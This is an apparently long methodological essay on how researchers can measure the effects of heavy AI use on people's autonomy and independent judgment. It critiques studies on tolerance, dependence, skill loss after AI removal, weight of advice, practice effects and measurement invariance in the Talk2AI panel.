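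The largest study, *Tolerance for Ambiguity Among Medical Students* (Geller, Grbic and colleagues, 2021), matched the Association of American Medical Colleges' entry and graduation surveys for 17,221 American medical students. It divided the students into thirds by their tolerance scores at entry. By graduation, scores had fallen by 0.67 standard deviations in the most tolerant third and risen by 0.60 in the least tolerant third. Geller and colleagues conclude that the direction of change depends on a student's starting tolerance.

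Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. People who score at an extreme once tend to score closer to the average the next time, because some of what made their scores extreme was temporary. In a normal distribution, the top third averages 1.09 standard deviations above the mean. If scores at entry and graduation correlate at .40 and the overall average stays the same, the top third at entry will average 0.40 × 1.09, or 0.44, at graduation. Their average falls by 0.65, and the bottom third's rises by the same amount.

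If Geller and colleagues instead divided the changes by the smaller spread of scores within each third, a correlation of about .60 would be enough. Both values are plausible. Wegwarth and colleagues followed up 263 of their students after a year and found that their two scores on the short Budner scale correlated at .61 to .63. The correlation would normally be weaker after four years. Measurement error makes the problem worse, and Stephens, Karim and colleagues (2022) report in *Reliability of Uncertainty Tolerance Scales Implemented Among Physicians and Medical Students* that these scales are less reliable for students than for doctors.

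So the figures give little reason to believe that medical school makes tolerant students less tolerant and intolerant students more tolerant. A study that split AI users in the same way would probably appear to show that AI reduces tolerance in the most tolerant users and increases it in the least tolerant, even if AI had no effect. The simplest protection is to use a reliable measure and compare heavy users with lighter users who had the same starting scores.

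### How self-determination theory measures autonomy

Most questionnaires on autonomy come from Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness to do well. Autonomy is the experience of acting willingly and endorsing what one does, competence is the experience of being effective, and relatedness is connection with others. Under this theory, people can rely on others and still act autonomously, as a woman does when she gladly leaves her tax return to an accountant.

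Some of the theory's questionnaires measure how far each need is met, for example whether people feel free to choose what they do. The Index of Autonomous Functioning, which Netta Weinstein, Andrew Przybylski and Ryan published in 2012, measures autonomy as a lasting disposition. Its 15 statements cover whether a person's decisions express her values, whether she takes an interest in why she acts as she does, and how easily pressure controls her. Agreeing with the statements about pressure, for example that she does things to avoid feeling bad about herself, lowers her autonomy score.

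These are sensible questions if the threat to autonomy is a controlling boss or parent. But a chatbot seldom pressures anyone, so a man who follows its every suggestion on what to cook, what to write to his sister and whether to change jobs could still get a high score. The index has no questions about where his options came from or what he would have chosen without the suggestions, and it can't show whether he can still decide alone.

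Results also depend on when people are asked. *The Human Factor in AI Integration* (Francis Xavier, 2025), a University of Vienna dissertation, reports that people's sense of autonomy at work rose slightly when they first used AI support. In a second study, with repeated use over several sessions, it dipped and then recovered as people got used to the AI. A researcher who stopped after the dip would have reported harm. The recovery is also ambiguous, because people may have regained control or become accustomed to having less of it.

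### Greater agency and lost confidence

Two studies with data from 2025 seem to give opposite accounts of what heavy use feels like. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google and the consultancy Gemic, reports on 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore. Participants recorded short videos of themselves using AI, and the researchers then interviewed them for about two hours in their homes and offices. A friend or relative joined four of the participants in each country for a further interview, so the researchers could compare accounts.

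Most participants said AI had made them more able to shape their lives. The parent of an autistic child (called Koh in the article) could now judge whether clinicians knew their subject. A woman in Singapore credited AI with speeding up her career and raising her pay. These gains mattered more to users than errors did. One business owner's chatbot was supposed to make an investor presentation but failed to deliver it ten hours before the meeting. She made it herself and kept using the chatbot. She felt AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80%.

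Beacock and colleagues use "agency" to mean the ability to take meaningful action in the world, which is broader than autonomy. People with unstable lives tended to report the largest gains, while some confident people with settled lives reported none. The study can't show how common either experience is, because it recruited people who already used AI every day. Anyone who had tried it, felt worse and stopped was unlikely to be interviewed. Google paid for the research, although Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory or may leave people less able later.

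*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. It asked them what AI dependence meant to them and whether it described them, and 74 agreed that they were dependent. Several of the 74 described losing skills or confidence. One programmer noticed their coding ability fading after switching from writing code to reviewing it. Another participant felt unable to make a decision without first talking to a chatbot, and a third wrote, "maybe I don't actually have as many skills as I think I do".

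Existing dependence scales did not identify these 74 people as dependent. On average they disagreed with the scales' items, many of which come from addiction research and concern distress or craving. For the item about being unable to bear losing access, they typically chose the strongest possible disagreement. The scales were still partly informative, since people who felt more dependent tended to score higher on several items. The main problem was where the scales would set the cutoff for dependence. Dependent users also used AI more often, typically several times a day compared with several times a week for others, but session length did not distinguish the groups.

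Both sets of accounts can be accurate, because they mostly describe different things. Koh was describing what a person can do with AI, while the programmer was describing what a person can still do without it. The same person can report both. Travis, an American in the ethnography, was relieved that AI helped him with data analysis at work, but when he caught himself wanting to ask it for a simple sum, he thought, "You're getting dumb." In Milton's survey, dependent users agreed more strongly than others that they used AI to improve their abilities.

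The questions may also have contributed to the difference. Beacock's interviewers asked people about their goals and their use over time, while Milton and colleagues asked directly about dependence. Neither team tested anyone's skills, so we don't know whether the programmer had become worse at coding or had only lost confidence.

Milton and colleagues interpret their results through self-determination theory and argue that delegating decisions to AI reduces autonomy. The theory doesn't quite support this, since a person can delegate willingly. The loss of confidence fits better under competence, which the theory treats as a separate need, and a panel that measured only autonomy might miss it.

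### Watching what people choose

To measure exercised autonomy, researchers need to observe choices in which the AI's recommendation conflicts with the person's own priorities. One way is to test whether people override a default. Suppose participants first rank what matters to them in a flat, such as quiet, price and a short commute. Some days later they choose between flats in 20 pairs, with an AI recommendation already selected in each. The recommendation fits the participant's ranking in ten pairs and conflicts with it in the other ten. The numbers below are invented.

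| | Overrides when the AI conflicts with own ranking | Overrides when the AI fits own ranking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 |
| Emil | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 |
| Fay | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 |

Emil overrides the AI most often, but regardless of what he said he wanted. Dana's choices follow her own priorities, which is visible in the difference between her two rates (0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7) but not in the total. Fay nearly always accepts the recommendation, though she might report feeling as free as Dana. Weight of advice is a related measure of how far people move towards an adviser's answer, but it works best for questions that have a right answer.

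Another measure is whether people consult AI. Researchers could offer participants an optional assistant for decisions that require facts they lack and for decisions that depend only on taste, and record when they open it. Consulting it should involve a small inconvenience, such as a minute's wait, because otherwise participants would have little reason not to. Someone who checks drug interactions with the assistant but chooses her own restaurant is using AI selectively. If she began to consult it about restaurants too over several years, researchers running the panel would see a change that a questionnaire on felt freedom might not show.

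Participants in these tasks may guess the purpose and override the AI more than they normally would. A low override score does not establish a lack of autonomy on its own, because Fay, for example, may have changed her mind about quiet flats or may reasonably think that the AI knows the neighbourhoods better than she does. Researchers should therefore measure priorities again shortly before the task, and afterwards ask people to explain a few of their choices.

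### Whether users are the authority on their own autonomy

There are good reasons to trust Fay's own account over the score. Autonomy depends on what a person endorses, and Fay is best placed to say what that is. Researchers who count deciding alone as more autonomous are also making a value judgment. Someone who depends on a personal assistant to get dressed and travel may be freer than someone who struggles alone, and would rightly object to a scale that treated this help as a loss of autonomy. Milton and colleagues similarly argue that measures of AI dependence must start from users' own experience.

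The main philosophical objection is that people's preferences can adapt to their situation. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), which made the problem well known, is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have argued similarly that deprived people's satisfaction with their lives is weak evidence that they lack nothing. In the case of AI, a man who can no longer write a difficult letter without help might come to think that writing letters is a waste of time. He would then sincerely endorse leaving them to a chatbot, and his felt autonomy would be high because of the dependence that researchers wanted to detect.

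Taken too far, the objection would let researchers dismiss any report they disliked. People also stop valuing skills for good reasons, as most of us have with long division. Researchers can help separate the cases by asking whether the preference would survive if the lost option came back. John Christman's account of autonomy adds a related condition, roughly that a person would not reject a desire after reflecting on how she came to have it. Researchers could give some willing participants a month of supported practice in unaided writing and then ask what they prefer. If the man could again write the letter and still chose to delegate it, his endorsement would be much more convincing. This isn't a neutral test either, because the practice might create an attachment to writing without AI.

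On balance, users' reports should settle whether they endorse the way they now use AI, but they are much weaker evidence of what users could still do without it or how they came to endorse it. A panel can improve on a single survey here because researchers can ask people at the first wave which decisions and skills they want to keep for themselves. If someone later hands one of these to an AI, researchers can show her the earlier answer and ask what changed.

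## Independent judgment: tests taken after the AI is removed

To find out what people can still do without AI, researchers have to take it away and test them. Some experiments have found losses, some gains, and some no change. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what people used the AI for, how soon afterward they were tested, and what the comparison group did in the meantime.

### Ten minutes of help

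The most direct evidence of a loss comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three short experiments with 1,222 people in total. The researchers randomly assigned each person to solve a series of problems alone or with a chatbot. After about ten minutes, they removed the chatbot and gave both groups the same three problems to solve unaided. Because the assignment was random, the groups should have been about equally able at the start.

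The first experiment, with about 350 people, used fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. People who had used the chatbot solved fewer of the final problems and skipped more than the control group did. The second experiment repeated this with 667 people and added a short pretest. The third, with 201 people, used SAT-style reading questions.

The table shows results from the second and third experiments. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The fraction results come from a check that included only the roughly 280 people who had solved all three pretest problems, in case more weak participants had dropped out of one group than the other. The d values for the fraction results are approximate because they are derived from the reported significance levels.

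| Final problems, without AI | Had used AI | Control | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions: solved | 78% | 85% | −0.26 |
| Fractions: skipped | 7% | 5% | 0.09 (not reliable) |
| Reading: solved | 76% | 89% | −0.42 |
| Reading: skipped | 8% | 1% | 0.42 |

The reading gap is about 0.4 of a problem per person. It narrowed only slightly, to 78% against 89%, when Liu and colleagues left out the AI group's two lowest scorers to make the groups equal in size.

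### Lost ability, lower motivation or a jolt

The control group may have improved, since ten minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to have made anyone worse at multiplying fractions. While the AI group was getting help, the controls worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems by hand. The first problem of the final test, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was also one of the practice problems in both fraction experiments. Control participants had worked it out themselves a few minutes earlier, unlike participants who had asked the chatbot for the answer.

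Liu and colleagues report that people who asked the chatbot for answers also did worse than on their own pretest. That looks more like a real loss, but the pretest was easier, with single-step problems such as 1/2 ÷ 1/4. Between pretest and test, the rate of skipping problems also rose by six percentage points in the control group, compared with 11 among people who had asked for answers and four among those who had asked for hints. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, though, and someone who wants to finish quickly will probably both ask for answers and skip problems later.

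Motivation explains at least part of the drop. Skipped problems counted as wrong, so we can estimate how much giving up added to the gap. In the reading test, the AI group solved about 83% of the problems it attempted and the control group about 90%. If the AI group had skipped as rarely as the control group, the gap would have shrunk from 13 points to about seven. In the fractions test, skipping accounts for only about a quarter of the gap. These estimates are rough, since people may skip problems they would have got wrong anyway, and people who have lost interest may answer carelessly. Participants were told that their pay did not depend on correct answers, so they had little reason to persist.

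Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem do not learn what they are capable of. Either effect could matter a lot if it built up over years, even in people whose ability was intact.

A third possibility is that losing a tool in the middle of a session is disruptive in itself. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues gave the controls in the last two experiments a sidebar of tips and removed it before the final problems. However, losing general advice is a much smaller change than losing an assistant that does the work.

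An experiment by Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, suggests that this jolt is not the whole explanation. They gave 393 people a set of documents of varying trustworthiness and asked them to write a reasoned decision about a civic question. Participants had a chatbot for the first third of the time, for the last third, throughout, or not at all. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start wrote worse essays than those who began alone, whether they later lost it or kept it. Among those given ten minutes, people with early access wrote better essays. If a panel study changed its time limit between waves, the effect of AI could therefore appear to change. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between conditions, so a questionnaire would not have detected either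 result.

Extra conditions could separate the three explanations more clearly. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the gap between the AI group and the controls.

| Added condition | Missed practice | Lower motivation | Jolt of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for each correct final answer | Gap mostly stays | Gap shrinks | Gap mostly stays |
| Hold the final test the next day | Gap mostly stays | Gap may shrink | Gap disappears |
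| Add a group that does an unrelated task for ten minutes | New group does as badly as the AI group | New group does better than the AI group | New group does better than the AI group |

The group given the unrelated task would be especially informative, because it would have neither practice nor AI. If it also solved only 76% of the reading problems, the right conclusion would be that AI had replaced some useful practice, as watching television would have. Over several years that could still cause a serious loss, but the remedy would be more practice, not necessarily less AI.

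### A week later

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they could not tell whether the drop would last until the next day. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) included a later test and reported a benefit. Contractor and Reyes brought 211 undergraduates into supervised computer labs to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing. Students had up to 35 minutes to study the topic and write an essay of about 500 words. Half of the labs allowed any AI tool, and the rest banned AI. All students then answered five multiple-choice questions without help. About a week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay, also without help.

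Students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. The gain was 0.27 standard deviations, or a third of a question. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, about 76% of the original gain. Only 68% of the students with access used the AI. If access made no difference to the rest, the average gain among users was 0.27 / 0.68, or about 0.40 standard deviations.

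The two sets of experiments differ in what the AI was doing. In Liu's, the chatbot could carry out the same step that the final test required. In the labs, students most often asked the AI to explain a concept, and those with AI spent 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching. The students' pay also depended on their performance, which gave them a reason to try after the AI was gone. Contractor and Reyes classified 49% of the AI users as working with the tool and 32% as having it do the work. The first group kept its test gains a week later, while the second group's essays improved only temporarily. As in Liu's experiment, students chose how to use the AI, so these differences may partly reflect the kinds of students who chose each approach.

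Using AI does not always help people learn something new. Riva and colleagues describe a trial in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged about 50% on a quiz immediately afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The assistant could write the code that the developers were supposed to practise writing, which fits the explanation that AI harms learning when it replaces practice.

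Differences of this kind can last for weeks. Knowledge at Wharton's *When does AI assistance undermine learning* describes a chess training experiment that compared students who could ask for AI help whenever they liked with students who received it only when the system provided it. The students who could ask freely learned less, and follow-up tests weeks after the training still showed the gap. Because both groups had AI help, the experiment can't show whether either would have done better without it.

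None of these tests measures independent judgment very well. Someone can remember what a gene-editing enzyme does without being able to tell a sound argument about it from a bad one. The second essays in Contractor and Reyes's study are a better measure, but the clear gains were in style, clarity and relevance.

### Patent lawyers after three months

A trial with patent lawyers tested something much closer to judgment. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 133 lawyers at 11 American firms to work with or without a custom AI drafting assistant for three months. The lawyers drafted patents from simulated inventors' notes after ten days and again after 90. Patent attorneys from another firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI. Both groups of lawyers then had to review and correct a patent draft without AI,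 which requires noticing errors and omissions in a text that may read well.

*AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that drafts written with the assistant improved by 0.34 standard deviations at ten days and 0.38 at 90. On the review done without AI, lawyers with at least seven years' experience did 0.45 standard deviations better if they had spent the three months with AI, according to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a summary of the study on a Korean developer forum. Less experienced lawyers who had used AI did no better on average than those who had not. In Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, Autor and Rodchenko add that the junior lawyers who had used AI had more strong results and more weak ones than juniors who had worked without it.

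Autor told *Fortune* that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*). He said this was because only people with a good mental model of the work could learn from the tool. This is plausible, since beginners often can't see why an AI's wording is better or worse than their own, whereas a senior lawyer can.

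But there is very little evidence about junior lawyers. According to the Korean summary, only 24 of them took the unassisted test, and seven of those were controls. For groups of 17 and seven, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √(1/17 + 1/7), or about 0.45 standard deviations, which is as large as the senior lawyers' entire advantage. The true effect on juniors could easily be a gain of the same size, or a loss. Seven people are also too few to show how widely junior lawyers' scores normally vary, so the split between junior and senior lawyers could be due to who happened to be in the control group.

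The result for senior lawyers is more informative, but it does not guarantee that experience protects people. Endoscopists found fewer growths without AI once they had got used to working with it. Of the 133 lawyers, 91 completed the study, and those who stayed may have been the ones who found it worthwhile. Google conducted the trial and paid its direct costs, and all of Autor's co-authors work there, as Lichtenberg points out. On balance, the trial is good evidence that three months of heavy use need not weaken experienced people's judgment, but weak evidence about beginners.

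### When the system fails

When an AI tool has an outage, researchers can see how its users perform without it, and they don't have to arrange a test. The main example is the customer-support rollout that Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied. According to Riva and colleagues, the assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average, and by 30% among the least skilled and experienced agents. Agents kept part of their gain during outages, so they must have learned something from the assistant that they could use without it. One likely explanation is that the assistant was trained on data from the company's best agents, whose methods newer agents could pick up by following its suggestions.

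An outage has some advantages over a laboratory test. Workers don't choose when it happens, they deal with real customers, and they have no reason to perform for a researcher. If the shock of losing a tool were always severe, performance should suffer during outages too. However, outages may coincide with other technical trouble, and they are usually too short to show whether a skill would last for months. Workers may also resolve more issues per hour because they remember good phrases and procedures, more than because of their judgment. A panel study could still record outages and compare each worker's results during them with that worker's results on ordinary days.

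### When following advice is good judgment

Independent judgment includes departing from AI advice when it is wrong, and a test with no AI can't measure that. For questions with numerical answers, researchers can use weight of advice. A participant makes an initial estimate, sees the advice and gives a final answer:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a woman estimates that 40% of households in her town own a pet. An AI gives 60%, and she changes her answer to 55%. Her weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 15/20 = 0.75, so she moved three quarters of the way to the AI's figure. The measure would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it completely. It is undefined if the advice equals the initial estimate, and erratic if they are close. For example, an initial estimate of 59%, advice of 60% and a final answer of 62% would give a weight of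 3. Researchers therefore need questions on which people's initial estimates usually differ substantially from the AI's advice.

Whether a weight of 0.75 is good or bad depends on the true figure. If the true figure is 58%, following the advice cut the woman's error from 18 points to three, but if it is 42%, her error grew from two points to 13. She moved equally far in both cases, so scoring every move towards the AI as a loss of independence would penalize her even when she got closer to the truth.

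We can work out how much weight she ought to give the advice. Let her own errors have standard deviation s and the AI's errors standard deviation t, and assume that the two are unrelated and that neither source is systematically too high or too low. If she gives the advice a weight of w, the variance of her final error is

(1 − w)²s² + w²t²

which is smallest when w = s² / (s² + t²). If her errors have a standard deviation of 20 points and the AI's of 10, the best weight is 400/500, or 0.80, so at 0.75 she was relying on the AI slightly too little. If a newer model brings its errors down to five points, the best weight rises to 400/425, or 0.94. A panel that ran for several years would then see people follow AI more and more closely, although their judgment might be as good as ever.

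To measure judgment, researchers have to give people both accurate and wrong advice and compare how they respond to each. Suppose Gita gives accurate advice a weight of 0.9 and wrong advice 0.3, while Hugo gives both 0.6. Over equal numbers of questions, both average 0.6, but only Gita is telling good advice from bad. If her weights were 0.9 and 0.7 two years later, her increased response to wrong advice would be a sign of declining judgment. Her initial estimates also show how well she performs unassisted, so a single task can cover both parts of the definition.

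The wrong advice has to contain mistakes that participants could reasonably notice, because believing an expert-sounding figure that nobody could check from home is not a failure of judgment. Wrong advice should also be fairly rare, because people who find that half of an assistant's answers are wrong will soon distrust it more than the one they use at work. The interface should also stay the same from wave to wave, because its design can affect how much people rely on the AI. Riva and colleagues describe an online experiment with 199 Americans in which design features that forced people to stop and think reduced their overreliance on AI recommendations.

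Many people may well resemble Hugo. According to the same review, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. That would happen if people often followed the AI when their own answer was right and overruled it when their own answer was wrong. But imperfect advice can still help. In another experiment in the review, with 1,500 participants, a chatbot that tended to agree with its users made their decisions more accurate when there was an objectively correct answer.

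### Taking the test again and again

A single test after AI use can compare groups, but following people over years requires repeated testing, and taking a test can raise a person's later scores. This improvement is called a practice effect. It happens because people remember particular questions and learn how to pace themselves and what kind of answer the examiner wants.

Parallel forms, which are different sets of questions designed to be equally difficult, prevent people from reusing answers they remember. Two forms are rarely quite equal, so researchers should vary the order. Contractor and Reyes wrote two essay prompts for each topic and randomized which one each student got first. Suppose form B is four points harder than form A, and that everyone would gain three points between waves on equally difficult forms. Scores will fall by one point for people who take A first and rise by seven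 for people who take B first. The average of the two changes is the true gain of three points.

Varying the order can't show how much of those three points is practice, so a panel also needs some newcomers at each wave. If returning participants average 74 and comparable people taking the test for the first time average 72, about two points come from practice. Practice effects cancel out in a comparison of heavy and lighter AI users only if both groups gain equally from each test. Heavy users might gain more if they later ask a chatbot to explain the questions, or less if they give up quickly.

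Secret use of AI during online tests is a harder problem, because heavy users, whose unassisted ability the tests are meant to measure, are the most likely to do it. Suppose heavy users would average 60 without help and lighter users 65. If 20% of the heavy users and 5% of the lighter users secretly use a chatbot and score 95, the heavy users' average rises to 67 and the lighter users' to 66.5, so the heavy users appear slightly better. If the share of heavy users who cheat grew from one wave to the next, heavy users would seem to be improving.

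Liu and colleagues did not supervise their participants, but asked them not to use other AI tools. They required answers to the fraction problems in fraction form to discourage calculators, but a chatbot can easily supply a fraction. Cheating in the AI group would have hidden part of the drop, while cheating by controls would have exaggerated it. The patent trial may have had the same weakness. Its registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), gave the lawyers a week to do up to four hours of tasks and had them report their own time, so only the lawyers would know whether they had used AI on the review meant to be unassisted.

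Proctoring reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Contractor and Reyes had staff in the room, asked students to put their phones away and kept logs of their ChatGPT conversations, but students in the AI group still broke the rules more often on the first test than the controls did. Their computers had opened with ChatGPT already logged in on a browser tab, which probably made cheating tempting. Contractor and Reyes estimate that the violations explain at most a modest share of the gain. Locking the browser during the test would be sensible, especially with heavy AI users.

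Supervising thousands of people at every wave would be expensive, but researchers could supervise a random tenth and test the rest online. In the example above, heavy users would average 60 under supervision and 67 online, while lighter users would average 65 and 66.5. A small difference between the settings might come from nerves or a noisy room. The much larger difference among heavy users would be a strong sign of secret AI use, and researchers could base their estimates on the supervised scores. This works only if the people invited turn up, and some heavy users are unwilling to do any work without AI.

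## Whether a score means the same thing at every wave: the Talk2AI panel

Supervision can prevent cheating on an unassisted test, but it can't keep people's understanding of a question from changing. On any questionnaire, a person may give a different answer in the third year because the question has come to mean something else to her. Panel studies therefore need measurement invariance, which means that a scale relates to its latent trait in the same way at every wave. Developers of AI questionnaires often test invariance only between groups. For example, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a nine-item scale of problematic AI use across nationality and gender in *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder*, but this can't show whether the items keep their meaning over time. An Italian panel described in *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) did include a test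 over time.

### Four weekly conversations

In spring 2025, 2,644 Italian adults registered for the study through an online survey company. Carrillo and colleagues randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 or Mistral Large. Each participant then had one ten-turn conversation a week for four weeks, always with the same model and on the same topic (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation). The researchers removed people who had missed sessions or given the same answer to every item, which left 770. The results therefore describe 29% of those who registered, and people who drop out may answer less consistently.

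Before each conversation, participants rated statements from 1 to 5. Eight were about trust in language models, and six were about need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy demanding thought. This trait is worth tracking in a panel of heavy AI users, because people who stop enjoying hard thinking may stop doing it.

Carrillo and colleagues dropped one trust item because it fitted badly with the others. The item, which stated that the final word is always one's own even if one generally trusts the model's results, was the closest to critical distance. It did not work as a measure of trust because people could agree with it whether or not they trusted the model. We can therefore learn little from the remaining seven items about whether people keep the final word.

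The need for cognition items split into two groups. Four were about seeking out difficult problems, and the researchers labelled the other two "diligence". But those two are also the only items where agreeing indicates a low need for cognition (one is that thinking is not one's idea of fun), so the split may come from the wording rather than two separate traits.

### From trait to answer

The usual model of a questionnaire item is

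item score = intercept + loading × trait + error

The intercept is the score we expect from a person whose trait is at the first-wave average, which we set to zero. The loading is how much the expected score rises when the trait rises by one unit. The error covers everything else that affects the score, such as a slip in answering or a passing mood.

Suppose a trust scale has four items, each with an intercept of 3 and a loading of 1. The average person scores 3 on every item, so the scale mean is 3. One item, as in Talk2AI, is about spending a lot of time improving one's prompts. A year later, new models work well with rough prompts, so people with the same trust as before agree less with this item, and its intercept falls by 0.4. The scale mean falls by 0.1, to (3 + 3 + 3 + 2.6) / 4 = 2.9, although nobody's trust has changed.

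A difference of a tenth of a point can matter. If the scale's standard deviation is 0.6, that difference is 0.17 standard deviations. With a panel of 400 people whose scores correlate .50 from year to year, researchers would have about a 90% chance of finding a statistically reliable decline, and they would probably look for its cause in the participants.

Changes in loadings distort the results in another way. If the prompt item's loading fell from 1 to 0.5 and its intercept stayed at 3, a person one unit above the average would drop from 4 to 3.5 on that item, and a person one unit below it would rise from 2 to 2.5. Trusting and distrustful users would appear to grow more alike.

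To look for such changes, researchers fit the model to all waves at once and require more and more of its parts to be equal across waves. If a requirement makes the model fit much worse, the part it applies to has probably changed. In *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS*, a study of well-being questionnaires among Flemish teachers, Van de Velde, Weijters and Levecque (2026) describe four levels of these requirements, each of which includes those of the level before.

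| Level | What must be equal at every wave | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which trait | Only the general structure |
| Metric | Loadings | How strongly the trait is related to other things, such as hours of AI use |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Average levels of the trait |
| Strict | Error variances | The spread and reliability of raw scores |

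A study that establishes only metric invariance can still be useful. Kırcaburun (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education*, gave questionnaires on AI use and critical thinking to 441 Turkish-speaking and 218 English-speaking students. He established configural and metric invariance between the two groups, so he compared their patterns of associations rather than their average scores. A panel with the same result could report that AI use and critical thinking had become more closely linked, but not that critical thinking had declined.

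Most studies skip the strict level because, as *Harmonisation of assessments of attention, social, emotional, and behaviour problems* points out, it does not affect comparisons of average trait levels. Carrillo and colleagues skipped it too. It would matter if a panel estimated the reliability of change from raw scores, because that calculation depends on how much error each wave contains.

### How well Talk2AI's scales passed

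Carrillo and colleagues report the following results for all 770 participants across the four weeks.

| Scale and level | CFI | Change in CFI | TLI | SRMR | RMSEA (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, configural | .891 | | .880 | .062 | .110 (.107 to .114) |
| Trust, metric | .918 | +.027 | .914 | .064 | .093 (.090 to .096) |
| Trust, scalar | .908 | −.010 | .922 | .064 | .089 (.086 to .092) |
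| Need for cognition, configural | .945 | | .933 | .053 | .085 (.081 to .089) |
| Need for cognition, metric | .955 | +.010 | .947 | .056 | .075 (.071 to .080) |
| Need for cognition, scalar | .944 | −.011 | .950 | .056 | .073 (.070 to .077) |

The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model reproduces the data than a model in which all items are unrelated, and its best value is 1. The TLI is similar but penalizes complicated models more. SRMR is the typical gap between the correlations in the data and those the model implies, and RMSEA is the misfit relative to the model's complexity. Lower values are better for both SRMR and RMSEA.

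Carrillo and colleagues conclude that both scales achieved scalar invariance, because the CFI fell by no more than .011 at the last step. The usual limit is .01, so need for cognition narrowly fails if we apply the limit literally. It passes under the combined rule from Chen's simulation study, which *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* summarizes. Under that rule, a scale fails only if RMSEA or SRMR also gets worse when the CFI falls, and in Talk2AI neither did at the scalar step.

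Methodologists don't agree on the limit. *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models* lists .01 and also a much stricter .002, and both Talk2AI scales would fail under the stricter one. *A comprehensive re-evaluation of the psychometric properties of the Kaufman survey* notes that some researchers accept .02, which both scales would meet. These limits come from a handful of simulations. When *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* reviewed them in 2017, none had compared more than two groups, whereas Talk2AI has four waves. *Construct validation of HER-WELL* adds that a fixed threshold for judging fit in one model often doesn't suit another, especially when people choose from a few ordered answers, and recommends simulating thresholds for each model.

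The lenient rules may also be popular partly because scales pass them. *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting* (Putnick and Bornstein, 2016) reviews published tests and reports that studies using indices such as the CFI tended to reach higher levels of invariance. A fall in CFI of .011 therefore doesn't mean much more than a fall of .010. It would be more informative to estimate the change in need for cognition twice, once with all intercepts equal and once with the least stable ones free to differ. If the two estimates nearly agree, the violation is too small to affect the conclusion.

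More seriously, the trust model fits badly even without any equality requirements. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* treats a CFI above .90 and an RMSEA below .08 as the minimum standard for fit, and a CFI above .95 and an RMSEA below .06 as good. The trust scale fails both parts of the minimum standard. Need for cognition has an acceptable CFI of .945, but its RMSEA of .085 is slightly too high. Carrillo and colleagues attribute the high RMSEA for trust to the model's complexity, but that doesn't explain the low CFI.

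When the basic model is wrong, small changes in fit are weak evidence that its parts are stable. In an extreme case, *Anger and Anxiety as Sequential Predictors of Fatigue*, a model of anger started with a CFI of .854 and an RMSEA of .206, and its CFI fell by only .001 and then .003 at the next two levels. The model passed by the usual rule, although it described the answers poorly at every level.

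The rises in CFI at the metric step are also odd, because requiring equal loadings constrains a model and so can't bring it closer to the data. CFI includes an adjustment for simplicity, but it is far too small to produce a rise of .027. The rises probably occur because Carrillo and colleagues used "robust scaled" figures, which apply a separate correction to each model, so differences between models partly reflect the corrections. The same problem may affect the falls of .010 and .011, so a difference of .001 is even less worth arguing about.

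In the first week, the trust model fitted almost perfectly (CFI .998) in a subsample of 365 people. It may have fitted poorly in the later four-week test because that test included 69 people, 9% of the sample, who had never heard of systems like ChatGPT. Carrillo and colleagues had excluded them from the subsample, reasoning that people could not validly report an attitude to a technology they did not know. In the first week these people had to guess what trusting a language model would be like, but by the second they had talked to one, so the questions probably changed meaning for them.

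### Why four weeks is an easy test

For everyone else, very little happened that could change the meaning of the questions, because they talked to the same model about the same topic for a month. Even a perfect result would show little about a panel that runs for five years and spans several generations of AI.

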